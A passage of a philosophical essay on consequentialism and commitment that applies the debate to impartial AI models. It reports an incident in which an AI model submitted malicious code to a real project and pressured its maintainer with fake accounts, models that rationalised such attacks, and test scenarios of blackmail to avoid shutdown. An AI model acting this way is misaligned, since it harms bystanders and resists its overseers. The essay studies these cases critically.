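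Consequentialists usually defend such evenings by arguing that people burn out without friends. Woodcock thinks this is probably true of close family, but that using it to justify lavish spending on a wide social circle would be self-serving. He also considers Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, who according to his co-workers lived like a "priest or a monk". In 1977 Nader publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, a former colleague who had joined the government, for supporting a longer deadline for carmakers to install air bags. He later explained that he put the people on the highway before loyalty to associates. When Woodcock wrote, Nader had been campaigning for more than fifty years and showed no sign of burning out.

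Nader may be a rare exception, and Woodcock notes that he grew up in a stable, caring family. But his case is a problem for this defence of friendship, which justifies friendships only for people who need them to keep doing good. If a consequentialist discovered she had Nader's stamina, she would have to conclude that her friends had lost most of their claim on her.

### Moving the condition higher

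A consequentialist can also stop assessing friendships one by one and assess only the outlook from which they arise, as Mason did. Baker and Maguire take seriously the worry that assessing the outlook will spoil whatever arises from it, but they are optimistic that it need not. They borrow John Rawls's argument that people can accept a practice of punishment for its social benefits and still punish a particular offender simply because he broke the law. They also cite Cocking and Oakley's remark that a doctor may be admirable even if she would stop practising once it no longer paid for her love of opera.

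Baker and Maguire are also less troubled by the ambitious philosopher than Cocking and Oakley were. Suppose the professor befriended the philosopher only to appear generous, each man knows all of the other's reasons, and they have still come to care about each other. Baker and Maguire call this pair vicious, but not necessarily alienated.

The trouble is that the more general the thing a consequentialist assesses, the more of her life she leaves to considerations that are not consequentialist. If she assesses only her general character, she will spend most of her days acting for her friends, her profession or her promises, each of which has its own authority. She avoids alienating her friends by applying her theory to less of her life.

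She may still be alienated from herself. Baker and Maguire imagine an education policy expert who works out that she would have slightly more impact if she managed a hedge fund and donated much of her pay. She loves policy and finds finance boring. Another character's main hobby is chess, but he would do somewhat more good by gardening, because other people could enjoy the garden. They think a theory that requires either character to change course for so small a gain would alienate people from their own lives.

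Someone who sincerely accepted the consequentialist standard might not feel this as a loss. Baker and Maguire reply that such a person would be even more alienated when judged by better ideals of what a self or a society should be. This assumes that those ideals have some authority apart from their consequences, which a consequentialist denies. They defend the assumption by treating some ideals, such as friendship and integrity, as starting points that any moral theory must accommodate. Most people will agree, but this defence gives Nader or the woman who organises vaccination campaigns no reason to change their minds.

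These small gains are a more serious problem for conditional commitments than emergencies are. Suppose the policy expert would leave her field only to help stop an epidemic. She is firm by all three standards. Leaving does not ordinarily occur to her as an option, she does not count small improvements as reasons to go, and she would stay in nearly any circumstances. If she would leave for a one per cent improvement, she has to keep the question open, count every such improvement as a reason to go, and stay only until something better turns up. Her commitment is conditional in both cases. Railton was right that a contingent commitment can be real, but how firm it is depends on how hard it is to meet the conditions for abandoning it. Consequentialists can have firm commitments if they ignore most opportunities to do slightly more good, though their own theory implies that they often act wrongly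 when they do so.

### Whom people trust

Mason's reply rests partly on a prediction that people would distrust a friend who was ready to leave for the sake of the greater good. Psychologists have tested something close to this. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies of how people judge those who would or would not sacrifice one person to save several. Participants regarded people who rejected the sacrifice as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as social partners and trusted them more in economic games. In 2017, Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets confirmed the main result with two studies they had run independently at about the same time.

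Refusing to kill someone and being loyal are different things, so *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), by Everett, Crockett and two colleagues, separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: readiness to harm one person for the sake of many, and impartial concern for everyone's well-being. Across four studies, the 2,086 participants consistently preferred people who rejected harming one to help many. Their preference for people who put family or friends ahead of strangers was weaker and depended on the role. They wanted such a person as a friend or spouse, but not particularly as a political leader.

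A much larger experiment in 2021 supported this distinction between roles, suggesting that impartiality can count in favour of a leader even though it counts against a prospective spouse. Everett and an international team asked 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders who took different sides in dilemmas over the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save more, and more trust in leaders who endorsed impartial concern. This held for both self-reported trust and a behavioural measure.

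These findings make Mason's prediction more plausible, but they do not test Juan's case. Participants compared people who favoured their families with people who favoured strangers. To test Railton's reply, researchers would have to compare two people who both look after their families, one of whom would live differently if he thought his way of life indefensible. The participants also judged people they did not know from a few decisions, whereas Linda has been married to Juan for years and knows how he behaves. Finally, the experiments measure how people expect an impartial friend to behave, and those expectations may be wrong.

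People who have given a kidney to a stranger provide evidence about actual conduct. *Social Discounting and Distance Perceptions in Costly Altruism* (2017), by Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues, compared a small group of these donors with people who had not donated. Participants thought of others at different social distances, from the person dearest to them to an acquaintance, and chose between keeping money and sharing it with one of them. Most people give up less as the distance grows. The donors' generosity fell less steeply, but they were no less generous to the people closest to them.

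This counts against the idea that anyone who cares unusually strongly about strangers must care less about her family. It is weaker evidence about devotion, because the task limits how much anyone can give up. If both groups would give up nearly the maximum for the person they love most, the task will not detect a difference between them. Donors also do not usually have to choose between the stranger and a husband or child, so giving up a kidney and a few weeks of work does not show that a woman would give up her marriage.

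Williams could accept all these results, because his claim is about what it is to be committed to something and what happens to the commitments of someone who looks at everything as a utilitarian does. A kidney donor need not be a utilitarian, and may find it unthinkable to leave her children. The tasks measure how people divide money and whom they trust, not which options a person is willing to consider or what she counts as a reason.

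Evidence could still bear on Venkatesh's version of the charge, because he meant it as a psychological claim that people who accept utilitarianism regard their projects in a way that rules out commitment. Researchers could ask convinced utilitarians who have been married for decades what would make them think of leaving. If many of them had never seriously considered leaving, a defender of the charge might reply that they do not fully accept utilitarianism. The defender would then need an independent test of acceptance to avoid assuming the conclusion.

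## Which replies would let an impartial AI keep its commitments?

An AI model that serves millions of strangers is closer to a political leader than to a spouse, so there is an obvious case for training it to be impartial. It would have no marriage or choir to give up, so Williams's complaint about people having to give them up hardly applies. It would resemble the woman who organises vaccination campaigns, whose one deep project is the general good. But the people who depend on it would still want some of its conduct fixed. Someone who lets a model read her email needs to know that it won't pass on her secrets whenever it calculates that this would do more good.

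For a model, a commitment can mean less than it did for Williams. It can be a principle that developers train the model to keep and that other people rely on it to keep. Railton, Scheffler, Herman and Korsgaard wrote about human beings, so applying their replies to AI requires inference.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. Most of it describes Claude's character. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

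Anthropic wants Claude to care about everyone its actions affect, but to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and it expects Claude's role to limit how far Claude steps in unasked to prevent harm by others. It therefore rejects negative responsibility and does not ask Claude to be an impartial maximizer. The constitution also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, and Claude is not supposed to weigh these constraints against anything else. Claude may grant that a persuasive argument for crossing one is interesting and still decline, even if it thought of the argument itself. The constraints cover only Claude's own actions, so it must never help to make such a weapon but need not do whatever would best prevent others from making one.

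These constraints are agent-centered restrictions in Scheffler's sense, and they work like Herman's limiting condition. A model in George's position would have to refuse to help with chemical weapons, even if a zealous rival would do the work instead. Anthropic's reasons for them are closer to Railton's. It thinks that in a few areas the stakes are so high, or good exceptions so rare, that a fixed response is worth the occasional mistake.

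OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), introduces its "red-line principles" by stating that human safety and human rights are paramount to the company's mission. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. On this approach, a model weighs outcomes only within limits that it does not trade off against those outcomes.

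In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the revision did not change the red lines. He describes the Spec's values as deontological rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character. He also regrets that the revision removed an instruction to love humanity, the nearest thing in the Spec to impartial concern.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for not making the general good the model's own project. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. Under the new Spec, the model should point out consequences a user may have overlooked, but not put its own judgement in place of the user's. Williams complained that utilitarianism turns a person into a channel between other people's projects and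 the best available decision. A model that is faithful to its users is designed to be a channel, which is wrong only if the arrangement estranges the model from its own convictions.

### What models say and what they do

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini et al., 2024) tested 15 language models on dilemmas that separate impartial concern from readiness to harm one person for the sake of many. Most of the models strongly favoured impartial concern and rejected such harm, the combination Everett's participants trusted in a leader. Those models are now out of date, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does.

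An incident in July 2026 illustrates that worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

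In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some trials they let the model continue, and in others they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and within scope.

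After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended somewhat on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

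In the runs where the models attacked, they considered possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They did not usually struggle with a moral judgement and then override it. When Mythos 5 did consider harm, it often found a bad reason to go on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

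Mythos 5 held to its task despite everything the researchers told it, but it did not hold to the principle against harming bystanders. On Ashford's account, such an agent lacks objective integrity even if it sincerely concludes that nobody will be hurt, because it is mistaken about what it is doing.

### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

Training can make good conduct more robust, depending on the kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a model can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, a model reading a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Without the training being studied, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of trials across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

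The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasoning about the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They then trained it instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best version of the first method with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

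A model that has learned only from cases is rather like Korsgaard's lawyer, who has a scruple about destroying wills but no reason that applies to the will in front of her. This gives some support to philosophers who want a commitment to rest on reasons the agent can grasp. But people can argue against reasons. If a model refuses to blackmail anyone because it understands what blackmail does to people, someone can describe a case in which blackmail would supposedly help the victim. Anthropic's policy of explaining most of its principles and holding a few fixed looks like an attempt to give a model both an understanding of its commitments and some resistance to such arguments.

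The trained model's answer about Kyle listed five options, starting with blackmailing him, and rejected that one at length as a violation of his privacy and a corruption of its own purpose. A person with a moral incapacity in Williams's sense would not have listed blackmail at all, so the training seems to have produced a different kind of firmness. But the model wrote this explanation for a reader, and the researchers had turned off its private reasoning in the training data, so the explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its decision.

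The experiments used older and smaller models, so these results may not extend to other settings. Anthropic had applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and if it also used them on Mythos 5, they did not prevent the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Jack Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on the inner mechanisms of its models, similarly wrote in his *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

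### Emergencies that anyone can invent

Railton would have a model acquire whatever dispositions do the most good over all its conduct, and keep to them even when it can see that an exception would be better. In Railton's example, Juan has Linda to keep him steady, and he also has the excuse that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. A model does not get tired or cynical in the way Railton had in mind, so that reason for not calculating does not apply to it, just as it seemed not to apply to Ralph Nader.

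An impartial AI has other reasons to keep its commitments. Williams warned that an opponent who knows how a utilitarian decides can manipulate him by raising the stakes, and a model's opponents can do this by typing a single sentence. Suppose a model guards a hospital's patient records and has orders to release nothing without authorization. A caller says that an unconscious patient in another town will die unless the model sends the file immediately. The figures below are invented and assume 90 genuine callers a year who have no other way to get the file, 50 units of good for each file that reaches one, and 20 units of harm for each file that reaches a thief.

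| The model's disposition | Invented stories | Good for genuine callers | Harm from thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Any number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yields to a convincing story, before word gets out | 10 | 4,500 | 200 | 4,300 |
| Yields to a convincing story, after word gets out | 1,000 | 4,500 | 20,000 | −15,500 |

Yielding does more good than refusing as long as there are fewer than 225 invented stories a year, but a disposition to yield leads people to invent them. A human records clerk can be more flexible, because a thief who fools one clerk still has to fool the next. Copies of a model all have the same learned parameters, so a story that works on one will probably work on the rest. Anthropic notes in Claude's constitution that consistent mistakes compound because the copies' choices are highly correlated, and that many people work hard to make Claude misbehave,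 using false contexts and clever arguments.

Users can make the problem worse by persisting. Juan's friend challenges him once and drops the subject if Juan has a good answer, but in an ordinary chat, a user whose argument fails can start again with a model that remembers nothing. If a model holds out 99 times in 100, which would be impressive in a person, the chance that it gives way at least once in 200 independent attempts is about 87 per cent. Railton's counterfactual condition makes a model vulnerable to this, because a model that would live differently if it thought its way of life indefensible can be offered endless arguments that it is.

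Feldman's skating pond also looks different when the people around it are copies. If they were all copies of the same adult and had seen the same things, they would all reason alike, go out to the child and fall in. So a model can't easily justify an exception by assuming its other copies will keep the rule.

This doesn't show that a single exception is wrong by Railton's standard. He judged an act by what it brings about, and one copy's releasing a file doesn't cause the others to do the same. If a caller supplies details that only a doctor at the bedside could know, releasing the file would be the right act. It may still be best for the model to be disposed to refuse, because thieves will learn to supply such details. Developers choose for all the copies at once, so they have to go by the total effect. Railton's distinction between the best disposition and the right act may therefore suit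 AI better than people, since developers can assess the disposition and the model can act on it. But his reply then depends on training to do for a model what love does for Juan, and the experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that training can't yet do this reliably.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Scheffler's prerogative lets a person fall short of the best outcome by up to M times what she would lose by bringing it about. If a model has no well-being of its own, it has nothing to lose, so the permitted shortfall is always zero, whatever M is. The model would have to bring about the best outcome every time, like an act consequentialist, and the prerogative would not protect its commitments.

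Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests in the relevant sense, but it would be unwise to give one this permission even if it did. In the blackmail test, the model that misbehaved reasoned that its shutdown would permanently end its ability to serve its assigned goal, and that the stakes were high. Suppose that being shut down would be 100 units worse for a model, and that M is 10. Scheffler's original rule would then permit it to blackmail Kyle as long as the outcome was no more than 1,000 units worse overall. His no-harm version would rule this out. Even so, the hospital needs to know that the model will refuse, and a permission to refuse doesn't guarantee that.

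The prerogative still matters to AI because the people who use it have lives of their own. If the choir member asks a model to help her plan Thursday's rehearsal, a strictly impartial model should suggest the food bank instead, and perhaps should help less enthusiastically if she insists. A model that accepted Scheffler's view about people could help her plan the rehearsal without judging her choice wrong. OpenAI's emphasis on helping people pursue what matters to them has much the same effect, though OpenAI does not base it on Scheffler's argument.

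### Limits and the facts they depend on

Herman's limiting condition doesn't require the agent to have interests or predict outcomes. A model can limit its conduct while it pursues whatever a user has asked for, and a larger emergency does not change the limit. Of the replies, this one fits hard constraints most naturally. It is also least affected when a model runs as many copies, because each copy should keep the rule whatever the others do, so it needs no assumptions about them.

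The incident at AISI exposes a weakness in the Kantian reply. "Do not attack real people" limits a model only if the model recognizes that it is dealing with real people, and Mythos 5 kept persuading itself otherwise. The reply also relies on a conscience that steps in when something looks wrong, but the models' consciences mostly did not, and they often attacked without considering harm at all. When they did have qualms, they used bad reasoning to dismiss them. Kantians have always needed agents to describe their own acts honestly, since a plantation owner who does not see his slaves as people can believe he is keeping every rule about how to treat people.

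One remedy is to write a rule that doesn't depend on the disputed fact. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. It also forbids the model to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. A model that followed the first rule would not have acted on the theory that the maintainer was invented.

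There is a little evidence that an explicit prohibition works better than information that leaves a model to draw its own conclusion. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples instead of all 25. That is a large improvement, but a prohibition that fails about one time in eight is still unreliable. The test also placed the prohibition in the model's own notes, whereas such instructions would normally come from the developer or the user.

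Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in these replays. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, it resembles a journalist who keeps her source's secret because she fears being caught. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so it may become harder to tell the two kinds of model apart.

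### Which self would keep the commitment?

Of these replies, Korsgaard's would make a model's principles firmest, since an agent that broke them would be undoing itself. It also requires the most of the model, which must have a self to undo. Her argument for the unity of a person relied on people having to do one thing rather than another, but a model runs in thousands of conversations at once, and one copy can keep a promise that another breaks. The argument has more force within one long task, where the model does have to do one thing or another. But Mythos 5 was working on a long task when it acted against the judgement it gave when asked.

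Some of the results in *Teaching Claude Why* look like the beginnings of a practical identity. The researchers trained models on documents describing Claude's character and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers changed the AI's name from Claude to something else, as if its principles were tied to the name.

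Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on documents about the constitution both "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The problem is that these models could describe Claude's values better than they adopted them, much as someone might know exactly what a good nurse does without thinking of herself as one.

If developers closed the gap, Moland's complaint about "one identity too many" might apply. One of the trained model's reasons for not blackmailing Kyle was that people ought to shut down an AI that would do such a thing. This is a good reason, but it is more about the AI's standing than about Kyle, and Williams would have wanted it to come second.

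### When the commitment is wrong

The value of keeping a commitment depends on how good the commitment is. A person who clings to a mistaken principle mostly harms her own circle, but a model repeats the mistake in every conversation where the principle applies. Claude's developers expect to make some mistakes. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* quotes a passage in which the constitution says that parts of the company's current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

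William D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* that standard versions of deontology would not make an advanced AI especially safe. He also argues that a system can be moral without being safe, or the reverse, and that developers should put safety first when it conflicts with morality. These arguments count against basing a model's principles on Kantian ethics as a whole. They count less against borrowing the form of Herman's limit and choosing its content for safety, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

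One criticism of consequentialist AI is that a model with long-term goals may decide that it has to subvert human control "for the greater good". A model that only carries out the day's instructions has no such goals to justify this. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach for this reason. The commenter's first thought, though, is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models will both end up with long-term goals, OpenAI's through the instructions that customers write.

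Both companies deal with mistaken commitments by having the model hold to its limits while it is working and letting the developer change them later. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Model Spec, the model should now support correction and shutdown and flag any decision it disagrees with. Keeping and revising commitments at different times offers a way out of Woodcock's dilemma about how often to reconsider a friendship, because the model doesn't have to choose between constant review and none. It also fits Venkatesh's point that people judge consequences better when calm than in an emergency, since nobody is pressuring the developer with a made-up story about a dying patient while it revises the document.

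A model that works this way resembles the subjects of Williams's colonial administrators, who live by rules that somebody else assesses on other grounds. The resemblance is weaker because both companies publish their documents, and Anthropic addresses its own to Claude and includes its reasons. But the arrangement depends on the developer being willing to hear that a limit is wrong. Anthropic concedes that a constraint may sometimes feel wrong to Claude, or even be wrong, and asks Claude to keep it anyway. The constraints cannot conflict with one another, because refusing to act never breaks any of them. In a case like Jim's, though, refusing would harm the captives.
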